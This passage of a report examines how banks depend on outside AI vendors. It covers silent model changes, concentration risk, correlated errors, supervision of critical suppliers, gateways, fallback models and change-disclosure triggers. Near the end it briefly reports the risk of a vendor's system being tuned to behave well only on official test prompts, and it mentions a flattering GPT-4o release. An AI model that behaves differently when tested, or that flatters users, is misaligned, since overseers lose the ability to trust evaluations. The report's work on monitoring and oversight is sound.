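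A bank could reasonably accept that delay for questions about credit cards, as long as it corrects the answers afterwards. The delay is far worse for the loan agent, because at 60 mismatched payslips a day, six weeks without comparisons would let through about 1,800. The bank should not go ahead unless its own loan software or an equivalent check compares the figures, even if the guidance would allow it to.

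The guidance does not relax binding law, which requires a US lender that turns down an applicant to be able to give specific reasons. If a hidden filter caused the agent to discard a valid payslip, the bank might tell the applicant that it could not verify their income. That explanation would match what the agent reported but mislead the applicant about what happened.

### Flexibility or responsibility without means

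Bankers have welcomed the US approach. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable" updates to the model guidance. On this view, a bank knows its own uses of AI better than a regulator writing for thousands of banks. A rule against using models with undisclosed filters could deny small banks the technology, because they can't make a large vendor disclose them. The rule would also apply equally to an assistant that answers questions about opening hours and an agent that checks loan applications.

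The opposing view is that the agencies hold banks fully responsible but give them little help. A bank remains liable for a system it can neither inspect nor keep from changing, and non-binding guidance gives the vendor no reason to cooperate. The proposal would further weaken the bank's position by removing the list of contract terms, which a bank can now cite to show a vendor that its regulators recommend audit rights. Trade groups wrote in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) that banks and their suppliers rely on the 2023 guidance to offer modern services.

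DORA strengthens a bank's bargaining position more, even though it places these duties on the bank and not on an ordinary vendor. Every EU bank has to ask for the same terms, so a vendor that refuses them cannot supply EU banks with services for important functions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer European financial customers contract terms written for DORA. But a bank may have to turn down a useful product because of one missing clause, and a vendor can agree to an audit right that few customers have the expertise to use. In the United States, the FDIC is instead working with trade groups on a body that would help certify suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

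The flexible approach is sound where a bank's own tests can replace what the vendor withholds. For example, the bank can check whether the assistant quotes the right credit score without knowing how a filter works. The approach fails for rare and serious errors, such as disclosing another customer's details, because a single round of tests could take more than two months of conversations. The bank would have very little evidence for its "reasonable judgment" about that risk.

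Notice of changes is also a much smaller request than disclosure of filters, and it would let the bank test in the week of a change instead of up to three months later. US regulators could explicitly recommend such notice for generative AI and still let each bank decide what to do when a vendor refuses.

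## What happens when many firms depend on the same vendors?

When a vendor gives a bank notice of a change, the bank can test for it the same week. But every other bank that uses the vendor gets the change too. If the change does harm, they may all seek help at once. Supervisors call this concentration risk, the danger that arises when one firm, or a whole industry, depends on very few suppliers.

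### Three kinds of dependence

In the simplest case, one firm depends on one vendor. The hypothetical bank would struggle if Salesforce's software failed, but it can see that dependence in its own contracts and plan for a failure.

When many firms depend on one vendor, one fault can reach all of them, though each bank's contract looks the same as it would if the vendor had few customers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. A bank cannot tell from its own files how many others are exposed to the same kind of fault.

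Finally, several vendors can depend on the same supplier of models, cloud computing or chips. Buyers easily miss this because they seem to have a choice. In the spring of 2026, a bank could have compared Salesforce's Agentforce, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ThoughtSpot's Spotter and found Claude in all three. If it had bought Agentforce and kept Copilot as a fallback, it might have had Claude behind both. Which products fail together also depends on the cause. ThoughtSpot ran Claude on Google's cloud and Salesforce ran it on Amazon's, so an outage at Amazon would have stopped Agentforce but not Spotter, while a flaw in Claude would have affected both.

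The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined where such overlaps occur in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The report divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. The FSB found that chips are the most concentrated layer and that cloud computing is also highly concentrated, while concentration among applications varies. A cloud outage stops an assistant within minutes. A chip shortage would not stop one that is already running, but it could leave every vendor short of capacity months later.

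Some companies also operate in several layers. Google, for example, sells cloud services, models and applications. The FSB notes that such companies may bundle their services or set prices that discourage customers from using other suppliers. A bank that replaces one Google model with another still has the same supplier.

Hidden dependence can also undermine a bank's own checks. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, which comments on later FSB proposals, warns that an AI system set to monitor another is not an independent check if the two share models, data or other dependencies. Suppose the loan agent misses 2% of mismatched payslips, and the bank adds a second AI system that also misses 2%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same mismatch 0.04% of the time, so with 60 mismatches a day, one gets through about every six weeks. If both systems run on the same model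 and make the same mistakes, the second catches nothing the first missed, and more than one mismatch gets through every day.

### Ten banks and one harmful change

Suppose ten banks each face a 5% chance per quarter of a harmful vendor change. The expected number of banks affected is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per quarter, whether they use ten unrelated vendors or all use the same one. But sharing a vendor makes the banks much more likely to be hit together. With unrelated vendors, the chance that all ten are hit in the same quarter is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With one vendor it is 5%, or about once every five years.

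The shared vendor also raises the chance that no bank is hit in a given quarter, from 60% (0.95¹⁰) with unrelated vendors to 95%. An industry that has moved to one vendor can therefore look safer for years.

Sharing a vendor can raise the average harm because banks in trouble often need the same help. If ten failures at once did exactly ten times the harm of one, the average would be the same whether ten banks shared one vendor or used ten unrelated ones. But suppose another vendor can take on only two extra banks at short notice. With ten unrelated vendors, more than two banks rarely need it in the same quarter, and the expected number left without a substitute is about 0.013. With one shared vendor, a harmful change leaves eight banks without a substitute, so the expected number is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, about thirty times as high.

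| Per quarter | Ten unrelated vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that no bank is hit | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that all ten are hit | About one in ten trillion | 5% |
| Expected number left without a substitute | 0.013 | 0.4 |

A bank that assesses only its own risk of a harmful change will see no difference between the two columns, because that risk is 5% in both. But its risk of being stranded is about 0.13% in the first column and 4% in the second, so the difference matters to the bank itself. To calculate its risk of being stranded, the bank would have to know which vendors the other nine banks use and which ones they plan to switch to in an emergency.

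Even a small hidden dependence can greatly raise the chance that all ten banks are hit together. Suppose the banks use ten different vendors, but all ten vendors run the same model, and about a fifth of each bank's 5% risk comes from that model. The chance that all ten banks are hit together is then about 1%. That is lower than with one vendor but about a hundred billion times higher than with vendors that have nothing in common. The inputs are invented, and different ones would change the exact figures, but there would still be a large increase because the chance that every bank is hit is at least as high as the failure rate of any part they all share.

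### Are large vendors more reliable?

A large vendor may, however, fail less often, because it can afford more engineers, more spare hardware and better security than ten small ones. The FSB accepts that well-resourced vendors can improve a bank's resilience, and adds that a bank with too many suppliers may struggle to manage its systems.

Suppose the large vendor's risk is 1% per quarter instead of 5%. The expected number of banks hit falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the expected number left without a substitute is 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, still six times as high as with ten small vendors. To match the small vendors on that measure, the large vendor would need a risk of about 0.16%, roughly a thirtieth of each small vendor's.

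So the objection holds where the total harm is the sum of the harm at each bank, but it is weaker where banks compete for the same limited help. If the assistant quotes wrong credit scores at ten banks, each bank can correct its own conversations, and the total number of faults matters most. If ten banks lose their loan agents on the same morning and all try to hire temporary staff, the large vendor's better record may not make up for the banks all needing staff at once.

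There is some evidence that large vendors are steadier. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's endpoints and a higher-than-average rate of changes at those of Fireworks AI, a smaller host. But not every change is harmful, and their method would have missed the Claude Code problems. CrowdStrike was also a large, well-regarded vendor. The US government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was unrelated to engineering. If anything, governments are more likely to restrict the most capable models, which a few large developers make.

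Large vendors probably run more reliable services, and a small bank choosing on its own has good reason to prefer one. But none of this evidence suggests a thirtyfold difference in reliability.

### What the surveys measure

The FSB first set out its concerns about generative AI in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the FSB (2024) announcement, rapid adoption could amplify several weaknesses in the financial system, including dependence on outside suppliers and markets that move together. The report was largely a warning about possible risks, and it called on authorities to monitor AI more closely.

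For its 2025 report, the FSB surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It also interviewed authorities, financial firms and AI vendors. Most authorities collected some data on AI adoption, usually by sending firms a questionnaire. Many asked how much of a firm's AI came from outside the firm. Few tried to establish which services were critical, and there was little sign that any had examined in depth how easily a firm could replace one. Authorities generally did not send the questionnaires to vendors.

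The best public figures come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK. They surveyed British firms in 2022 and 2024, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) summarises the results.

| UK financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that outside companies implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of all those named | 18% | 44% |
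| Top three cloud providers' share | Not given in the summary | About 75% |

Outside companies provided a third of all AI uses, and firms rated only about 16% of these as highly material. About one use in twenty was therefore both outsourced and highly material. This is somewhat reassuring, but firms rated their own uses, and some may have been slow to notice that a tool their staff liked had become essential.

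As the top three providers' share rose from 18% to 44%, the chance that two randomly chosen mentions of a provider both name the same one of the three rose faster, from about 1% in 2022 to about 6.5%. Both figures assume that the three have equal shares, so the later one is 3 × (0.44 ÷ 3)². Unequal shares would make both higher. The same calculation for clouds in 2024 gives about 19%, so two firms with different model providers may still be quite likely to share a cloud.

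These shares count how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it or for what, so a provider used for one bank's lending decisions counts the same as one used for another's meeting notes. If some firms that used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud named Microsoft and others named OpenAI, the survey would also have understated how many relied on the same model.

The figures are also two years old, which is a long time for this technology. In June 2026 the FSB still linked to the 2024 survey as evidence on adoption. Other countries publish less detail. The Swiss regulator found in 2024 that more than 90% of the firms using AI were using generative chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller firms had no AI of their own. In Japan, a 2024 survey found that many firms bought AI from vendors, and some used open-source models to avoid relying on a particular vendor.

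The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, describes the suppliers as highly concentrated at several layers. It also warns that vendors may change the models behind their products without adequate notice. According to Turner's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version was published on 15 October and contains twelve voluntary practices. The last covers outside suppliers, including concentration in the supply chain. In June, the FSB (2026) said that it had not developed the practices to address recent risks from frontier models, though some of them would help.

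Under the twelfth practice in the consultation version, each bank records its exposure to AI suppliers and, for important uses, plans to switch to another vendor or do the work by hand. This is sound advice for one bank, but ten banks could follow it and name the same alternative vendor, in which case each plan would work only if the other nine banks didn't need theirs. An authority that collected the ten plans would see the problem. The FSB comes close to this when it suggests that banks run joint exercises with their AI suppliers.

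Authorities have measured that outside companies implement a larger share of British firms' AI uses than before, and that the top three model providers make up a larger share of the providers those firms name. The claim that one vendor's fault could damage many banks through their AI is an inference from those figures and from experience with other technology. The inference is reasonable, but the extent of the damage would depend on how critical the uses are and how easily banks could replace them, which authorities have hardly begun to measure.

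### Do similar models make similar decisions?

An outage affects all of a service's users in the same way. A shared model could also cause harm while working as designed, if it leads many firms to make the same mistake. The FSB is concerned about herding, in which firms buy or sell the same things at the same time. If twenty funds ask similar models about the same bad news and all sell, the price falls further than the news justifies, and the fall may prompt more selling.

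Suppose 10,000 people with genuine payslips each apply for a loan at three banks, and each bank's agent wrongly rejects 3% of them. If the errors are unrelated, the expected number of people rejected by all three banks is 10,000 × 0.03³ = 0.27. If all three agents run on the same model and reject the same payslips, all three banks reject the same 300 people. Each bank's error rate is 3% in both cases, so no bank would see the difference in its own tests.

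In 2025 the FSB reported that authorities had no direct measure of how AI makes markets move together, and that there was still little empirical evidence of an effect on market outcomes. Only a few authorities were collecting data on this effect. Others could count how many firms use each popular model, or look for links between AI adoption and price movements, but it is hard to prove that AI caused a movement when firms do not disclose how they use it.

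The FSB cites one early attempt at measurement, a 2024 working paper in which Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. They found consistent links between outages and trading volume, how much returns varied, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages are useful for this comparison because traders don't choose when they happen. The result suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for its absence to show up in market data. It does not show that ChatGPT leads them to trade in the same direction, which herding requires.

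There is better evidence that copies of one model share tendencies. Miao and colleagues' test for resellers works because each model tends to choose different letters, numbers and colours. Two banks that use the same model presumably also share any tendencies it has in assessing payslips. But added instructions can disrupt these tendencies, and every bank writes its own instructions. Choosing colours is also very different from assessing income. It is still unclear how much of a model's shared behaviour remains when ten banks build their loan agents separately.

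Supervisors could answer part of this question with a fairly simple test. They could give two banks' loan agents the same 1,000 test applications and count the errors they have in common. If each agent gets 3% wrong and the errors are unrelated, they should share about one error. If they shared fifteen, the agents would have a common weakness, even if the banks' contracts named different vendors. Two banks might also share errors because some applications are hard for any system, so supervisors would need to test a pair of agents on different models for comparison.

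If ten banks download the same open weights and run them on their own machines, an outage at one bank leaves the other nine running, but all ten share the model's flaws. The FSB expects this danger to grow as firms give AI more autonomy in markets, since there is then less chance that a person will hesitate before acting on a bad answer.

### Who supervises the vendors?

Guidance addressed to banks can make each one more careful, but no bank can require a vendor to say which competitors it serves or how they would all cope with the same failure. A supervisor with authority over the vendor can ask for this information, and the EU, the UK and the US have each given supervisors some such authority.

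DORA, the EU law that prescribes terms for banks' technology contracts, also lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical. They consider how many financial firms a supplier's failure would affect, how important those firms are and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The authorities must update the list every year, so they could add a model developer later.

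One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each designated company. It can demand internal documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to the company's use of subcontractors. If the company refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total. The recommendations are not binding, but if the company ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

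The UK regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025 but had no companies to supervise for its first eighteen months, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The first four, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026, are the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that they are supervised because many firms rely on them, so a failure could affect several firms or markets at the same time.

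None of the four designated companies is a specialist AI developer. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had recommended earlier in the year that the Treasury designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. AI providers may still be designated, because Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme with further designations expected. HM Treasury (2024) expected to need around six months to decide on each recommendation from the regulators. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* finds the UK process more flexible than the EU's, with indicative deadlines and more time for a company to argue its case.

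The British regulators can gather information from the four companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government puts four cloud providers under watch by financial regulators*, these powers cover only the systemic services the companies provide to the financial sector. All four publicly supported their designation, which makes some sense because a vendor can reassure banks by telling them it is supervised.

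The United States has no such list, but it has an older law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company for certain services, the Act lets federal regulators examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. It covers tasks such as sorting cheques and preparing statements, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". An agent that reads payslips and checks the figures fits that description fairly well, so regulators could probably examine the company that supplies it. It is less clear whether they could examine a model developer two contracts away from the bank.

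| | Companies covered | AI model developers | What supervisors can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 19 on the first list | No specialist developers | Documents and inspections, with daily fines for refusal |
| UK | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle entities | No specialist developers | Information, evidence of resilience, and compliance with rules |
| US | Any company that performs covered services for a bank | Unclear | Examination of the work as if the bank did it |

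The designated cloud companies could give regulators some information about AI. AWS hosts Claude for its customers, so it would know when it added or removed a version, and roughly how many financial firms would lose access if the service failed. British regulators could ask for this information if they treat AWS's model-hosting service as one of its systemic services. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, but the regulators' authority comes from the services that the designated companies sell to financial firms, and may not extend to how another part of the group trains a model.

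The UK regime is also narrower than its name suggests, because its powers concern the continuity of critical services. A cloud outage clearly threatens continuity, but a faulty update may not. For example, an update could leave ten banks' loan agents running but make them accept false payslips, which could cost the banks more than an outage. To use their powers in such a case, regulators would have to treat a loss of accuracy as a kind of disruption, and it is not clear that they will.

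The bank's card assistant would fall largely outside this oversight even in London or Frankfurt. It depends on Salesforce, Anthropic and AWS, and only AWS is on the British and European lists. If the assistant began giving wrong answers at many banks at once, the cause would more likely be Salesforce's templates and filters or Anthropic's model than AWS's services.

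## How can a firm gain more control, and at what cost?

Supervisors may never examine Salesforce's templates or Anthropic's model for the bank, so the bank has to get more control itself. It can ask for better terms, put its own software between its programs and the model, keep a second model ready, or run a model on its own machines. Each step makes the bank less dependent on the vendor's controls and usually costs more than the one before.

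### Contract terms

A contract can improve all four abilities, since a vendor can promise logs, a place to test, a stop function and time to leave. Asking for these terms costs little more than lawyers' time, so any firm can afford to try.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* (2025) gives a smaller firm a good starting list of contract terms. It adds no new duties. The suggested terms include prompt notice of a security incident, deletion or transfer of data at the end of the contract, and "the ability of the Covered Entity to reject the use of certain subcontractors". The contract might also let the firm demand a fix or leave early if it reasonably concludes that the supplier has broken a material cybersecurity term.

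But the department wrote its list for cybersecurity, so a bank that copied it would hear about a data breach but not a new filter. The suggested AI clause covers acceptable use and whether the supplier may train models on the bank's data. It doesn't cover changes in how the AI behaves.

Guidance from Singapore comes closer. Project MindForge is a group of 24 banks, insurers and other companies led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, and it has published a handbook on managing AI risk. Fintech News Singapore, in its account of the handbook, recommends that contracts require notice of material changes such as "new AI features, significant model retraining, changes to data handling practices". That list still omits filters, hidden instructions and routing, which were behind most of the incidents at xAI and Anthropic. A fuller clause for the bank might read:

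> The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, hidden instructions, filters or routing behind the service, and will keep the previous model version available for 90 days. It may make urgent security fixes at once, but will report them within two business days.

Software vendors have their own reasons to give customers some of this control. *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, written by the European trade body AFME with several global banks, explains that a bank has to assess any new generative AI feature, however minor, before it accepts a release. If the vendor bundles that feature with unrelated improvements, the bank may block the whole release. AFME therefore asks vendors to ship AI features separately, announce them early and let customers turn them on or off for particular users or groups. It also asks vendors not to exaggerate how much AI a product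 contains, because this triggers unnecessary assessments.

Sources differ on how often vendors agree. Fintech News Singapore thinks most will accept a notice clause on request. The Consumer Bankers Association, in its May 2026 report with three other US trade groups, describes banks that struggle to get information or contract terms from dominant suppliers and "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". Neither gives figures. Both could be right about different companies, since a software maker could lose a sale at renewal, while a leading model developer would barely notice losing one mid-sized bank. The bank should probably make its requests to Salesforce at renewal.

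If a mid-sized bank can win only a few contract terms, it should put notice of changes first, then logs it can export, then the right to leave without penalty. Audit rights can wait, because the bank has few people who could usefully audit a language model.

Even a good contract leaves gaps. Anthropic is not a party to the bank's agreement with Salesforce. The bank may also be unable to tell when the vendor has broken a promise, so it needs to check each promise itself. If the contract guarantees the same model version until March, the bank should still run its own tests in January.

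### When the vendor refuses

Under New York's guidance, a firm that has little choice of vendor, or depends on an old system it cannot easily replace, should document the risk, add compensating controls and keep checking whether a better supplier has appeared. The guidance's examples of such controls are monitoring, segmentation and contract triggers.

The bank could monitor the card assistant with its own test questions. It could also use segmentation, which means separating systems so that a fault in one cannot spread. For example, it might give the assistant the help articles but no access to account records. That would remove most of the risk that the assistant discloses another customer's details, the kind of rare error that tests are worst at finding. However, the assistant would also be unable to tell customers their own balances.

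A contract trigger is a right that takes effect only if a specified event happens, such as a right to end the contract if the vendor changes the model without notice. A vendor may grant it more readily than an audit right, because it requires nothing of the vendor unless that event happens.

In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB recommends more testing before launch, starting with low-risk uses, and closer human oversight. It calls such controls "sub-optimal" and accepts that a bank may have to do without the product if they are not enough.

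The MindForge handbook deals with vendors that answer only some of a bank's questions. According to Fintech News Singapore, vendors tend to decline questions about training data, often because it is commercially sensitive, and most firms have no written process for deciding whether to press further. The handbook provides a form, the AI Card, for the vendor to describe the model, its intended use, its limits and how the customer can monitor it. A firm can decide in advance which missing answers it will tolerate and what it will accept instead, such as a report from an outside auditor who inspects the vendor's safeguards without passing on the details.

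Another substitute is an indemnity, a promise to cover the firm's losses. For example, a vendor that won't disclose its training data may offer to pay if somebody sues the firm over copyright. The handbook treats indemnities as a limited defence, because they pay out only after the harm is done and money cannot repair a customer's trust. A copyright indemnity also wouldn't cover losses from a wrong credit score.

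A broad indemnity could still help prevent losses by giving the vendor more to lose. In the earlier example with made-up figures, giving notice of changes saved the vendor only $12,000 a year in credits. If the vendor had to cover the bank's full losses, giving notice would save it $240,000 a year, enough to cover the cost of the notice. Because broad indemnities expose vendors to these larger losses, vendors will resist them, cap them or charge for them.

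The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has given these methods some support. In its proposed guidelines, it expected firms to test third-party AI with their own data, to test more where the vendor disclosed too little, and to update contracts to include audit rights and require vendors to give notice when they introduce AI, according to Mondaq's summary, *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. MAS issued the final guidelines in October 2026. They cover third-party AI and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

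### A gateway the bank runs

A bank can get better records without anyone's agreement if it controls the route to the model. A gateway is a program that receives all of a firm's requests to AI models and passes them on. When the loan agent asks a model to read a payslip, the gateway checks that the bank has approved that model, removes details the model doesn't need, saves a copy and forwards the request. The answer returns through the gateway, which can block it. The AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes controls such as an AI firewall and filtering by user, application and model.

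The gateway restores much of the bank's ability to monitor and override the AI. The bank owns the log, decides how long to keep it and can compare it with the vendor's. Firms had no log of their own to check against when entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. The gateway can also send a fixed set of test questions every night and raise an alarm if the answers change. To switch models, the bank changes one setting in the gateway instead of editing every program. The gateway still can't see inside the vendor's service, and its log records only the model name that the vendor returns.

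Storage is cheap, because 120,000 conversations a year at 100 kilobytes each would take up about 12 gigabytes. Staff cost more: if the gateway needs half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the firm would spend $100,000 a year on it. A mid-sized bank can afford that for an important use, but a small credit union probably can't.

A gateway can also fail. If the vendor's service and the gateway each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. The conversations the gateway saves are also a tempting target for thieves. A firm that rents its gateway depends on another vendor as well. For example, LLM Gateway's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 when the gateway company suspended it.

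The bank has to make sure that nobody bypasses the gateway, the way a developer could bypass Amazon Bedrock's log by using a different endpoint. The simplest way is to give the vendor's credentials only to the gateway.

None of this helps much with the card assistant. Salesforce's own systems send the prompt to AWS, so the request never crosses the bank's network and a gateway there can't intercept it. The same is true of most AI built into purchased software. A bank could record what employees type and what they see in reply, but it would miss the template, the model version and any documents the software added.

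The bank has two partial ways around this. First, the chat window is on the bank's website, so the bank may be able to save each customer's questions and the assistant's answers. That would give it an independent record, enough to find the two hundred people who received a wrong credit score. Second, if the software lets the bank connect its own model, the bank may be able to enter the gateway's address as the model's address. The gateway would then receive the finished prompt, including the software maker's text. Whether this works depends on the product, and the software maker can withdraw the option.

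### A second model and a rehearsed exit

A gateway makes it easy to send requests to a different model, but the answers may not be usable. Instructions that suit one model can fail with another. Even a new version of the same model can cause problems, as GPT-4's formatting marks did in 2023. A different developer's model may also differ in which questions it refuses and which payslips it misreads.

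The bank therefore has to redo its tests, because a 2% error rate on the old model doesn't show how often the new one will be wrong. Its validators have to review the new model too, because they approved a particular model for a particular task. Lawyers have to read the new vendor's terms on data retention and human review, which vary even between two clouds that host the same model. All of this takes weeks, so the bank has to finish it before it needs the second model.

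According to the trade groups' report, alternatives to the biggest cloud and AI companies "often do not exist". That claim is too strong for the language model itself, since several developers sell models that could read a payslip. It is closer to the truth for the software around the model, where a bank keeps its customer records and templates. The report gives no figures for the cost of switching, but the bank can estimate the cost of keeping a second model ready.

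Suppose the firm runs the full accuracy check on the second model four times a year, at 57 hours each, and spends another 100 hours of engineers' time updating the instructions. At $50 an hour for checking and $100 for engineering, that comes to about $21,500 a year. The alternative is to do the work by hand during an outage. Suppose the outage lasts 19 days, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 did, and each temporary employee costs $400 a day.

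| | Card assistant | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people needed | 3 | About 13 |
| Cost of 19 days by hand | About $23,000 | About $99,000 |
| A second model pays if such an outage comes | Almost every year | At least once every four or five years |

The figure for the loan agent assumes 600 files a day and ten minutes of an employee's time per file. On these numbers, the bank should plan to use people as the backup for the card assistant and keep a second model as the backup for the loan agent. But the comparison makes the human fallback look better than it is, because it assumes that the bank can find trained people immediately, even if other banks are looking for them too.

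The bank can also use the second model between outages to check the first. It can send the second model a copy of every loan file and compare the two models' conclusions, without acting on the second's. Suppose they normally disagree on 4% of files, or 24 a day. If the number jumps to 60 a day, one of the models has probably changed, and the bank finds out within a day or two instead of waiting up to three months for the next round of tests. Staff also know which files to look at first. Running both models roughly doubles the usage fees and gives a second company access to customers' payslips.

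The second model should come from a different developer, because Claude on another cloud would share any flaw in the first.

A firm can't rely much on an exit plan it hasn't tested. New York's guidance asks firms to draw up a transition plan for critical services, with timelines and named roles, and to consider testing parts of their continuity plans with the supplier. For the loan agent, the bank could simply switch off the first model for an afternoon. This would show whether it still has access to the second model, because a Bedrock customer can lose access to an old model it leaves unused.

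The guidance also advises firms to secure legally required records before the supplier returns or destroys their data. A bank that closed its Salesforce account before saving its audit trail could lose those records, which could be expensive.

### Running an open model

The most complete remedy is for the bank to download a model's weights and run them on its own machines. The bank then has nearly full control over monitoring, testing and overriding the model, and no vendor can withdraw it.

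Open-weight models generally trail the best closed models by some months. This gap matters a lot for hard work such as writing complex software, but it may not matter at all for reading payslips. A bank can't tell from general benchmarks whether the gap matters for its own work, so it has to run its own test files through both kinds of model.

A small difference in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a stable model. Suppose a hosted model gets 2% of card questions wrong and an open one gets 3% wrong. With 10,000 questions a month, the open model gives 1,200 more wrong answers a year. If a silent update doubled the hosted model's error rate and the bank took six weeks to notice, the update would add about 300 wrong answers. Even with one such update a year, the hosted model would still give fewer wrong answers unless the open model's error rate were below about 2.25%.

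The trade-off is different for errors that the bank can't correct afterwards. The bank might accept slightly lower accuracy from a model whose faults it has studied for a year, because it can build checks around those faults but not around ones it hasn't seen yet.

Whether a firm can afford to run its own model depends on its scale. Suppose a small bank handles 120,000 conversations a year and needs three specialists at $200,000 each and $150,000 of hardware. That is $750,000, or $6.25 per conversation. A very large bank with 60 million conversations might spend ten times as much in total but only about 12 cents per conversation. An employee who costs $400 a day and handles 75 conversations costs about $5.30 per conversation, so the small bank would spend more running its own model than using employees without AI.

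The bank also takes over work the vendor used to do. When somebody finds a new way to trick assistants into revealing account details, the bank has to find out about it, write the filter and test it, perhaps over a weekend. Controlling the file also doesn't prevent careless changes inside the bank. An employee who can edit the assistant's instructions without anyone else's approval could do what an xAI employee did to Grok, so the bank needs the review process it would want from a vendor.

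As a middle course, the bank can rent an open model from a host. Several companies often serve the same weights, so the bank can leave one host without changing models, and it can keep a copy of the weights in case they all stop serving them. It gives up some stability, since nearly all the changes Chauvin and colleagues detected were to hosted open-weight models. Replicate's content-based version codes lessen that problem. For a mid-sized bank, a rented open model makes more sense as a fallback than as the main system.

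### What firms can do together

Banks mostly ask vendors the same questions. The trade groups propose a "common app", a standard set of questions that each vendor would answer once and regulators would accept as basic due diligence. The United States has more than 4,000 banking organisations. If each spent 30 hours on the basic questions for one vendor, and shared answers cut that to 10, together they would save more than 80,000 hours, some of which could go into testing their own assistants.

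The *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025), from the trade finance industry association ITFA, provide some of the groundwork. They set out a common framework for financial firms and vendors, with an example model card and an overview of requirements for AI vendors. But a bank can't learn from a shared form how often its own assistant misquotes a credit score, and a vendor that completes the form once for all its customers may give cautious, general answers.

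Firms can gain more control through a pooled audit, in which several firms appoint one auditor to inspect a supplier for all of them. The FSB's consultation mentions this as an option. If an audit cost $300,000 and twenty banks shared it, each would pay $15,000. Together, the banks can also hire an auditor who understands language models, and a vendor would rather be audited once than twenty times. But the banks still need the right to audit the vendor, which many smaller banks lack.

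Certification needs less cooperation. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company has to pass an outside audit. The certificate covers how the company governs its AI, not how a given model behaves. A model can pass a company's testing process and still behave badly, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did at OpenAI. The FSB notes that such tools are generally not designed for financial firms.

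The trade groups would like regulators to accept reports about vendors that refuse to provide necessary information, as the UK's PRA already does in some cases. They also ask examiners not to criticise banks for failing to get information that vendors won't sell or share. The second request is fair to banks but might weaken the first. A bank can press its vendor for information by saying that its examiner will object, but it couldn't do so if the examiner had promised not to.

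Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would bind the vendors instead. The rules would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
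| Component | A change to hidden instructions, filters, retrieval, tools, routing, computing effort or tokenizer | Record and disclose it within a set period |

The component trigger would help the bank most, and it avoids arguments about thresholds. It would have covered the lower effort setting in Claude Code, the instruction to write less and the edits to Grok's prompt. It would not have revealed the bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning, because Anthropic didn't know about the bug. A drift test might have revealed it.

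The bank might also receive too many notices to handle. If three vendors each changed five components a week, it would receive 780 notices a year, and reading them for 15 minutes each would take 195 hours. Vendors would need to mark which changes are likely to affect answers, which would bring back some of the judgement the trigger was meant to remove.

The other two triggers depend on thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall give only illustrative ones. They also warn that a vendor could tune its system to behave consistently on the official prompts while its behavior drifted on others. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders test with secret ones, would make this harder. Makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to disclose changes and retest, but nobody has shown that this approach would work for software that changes every week.

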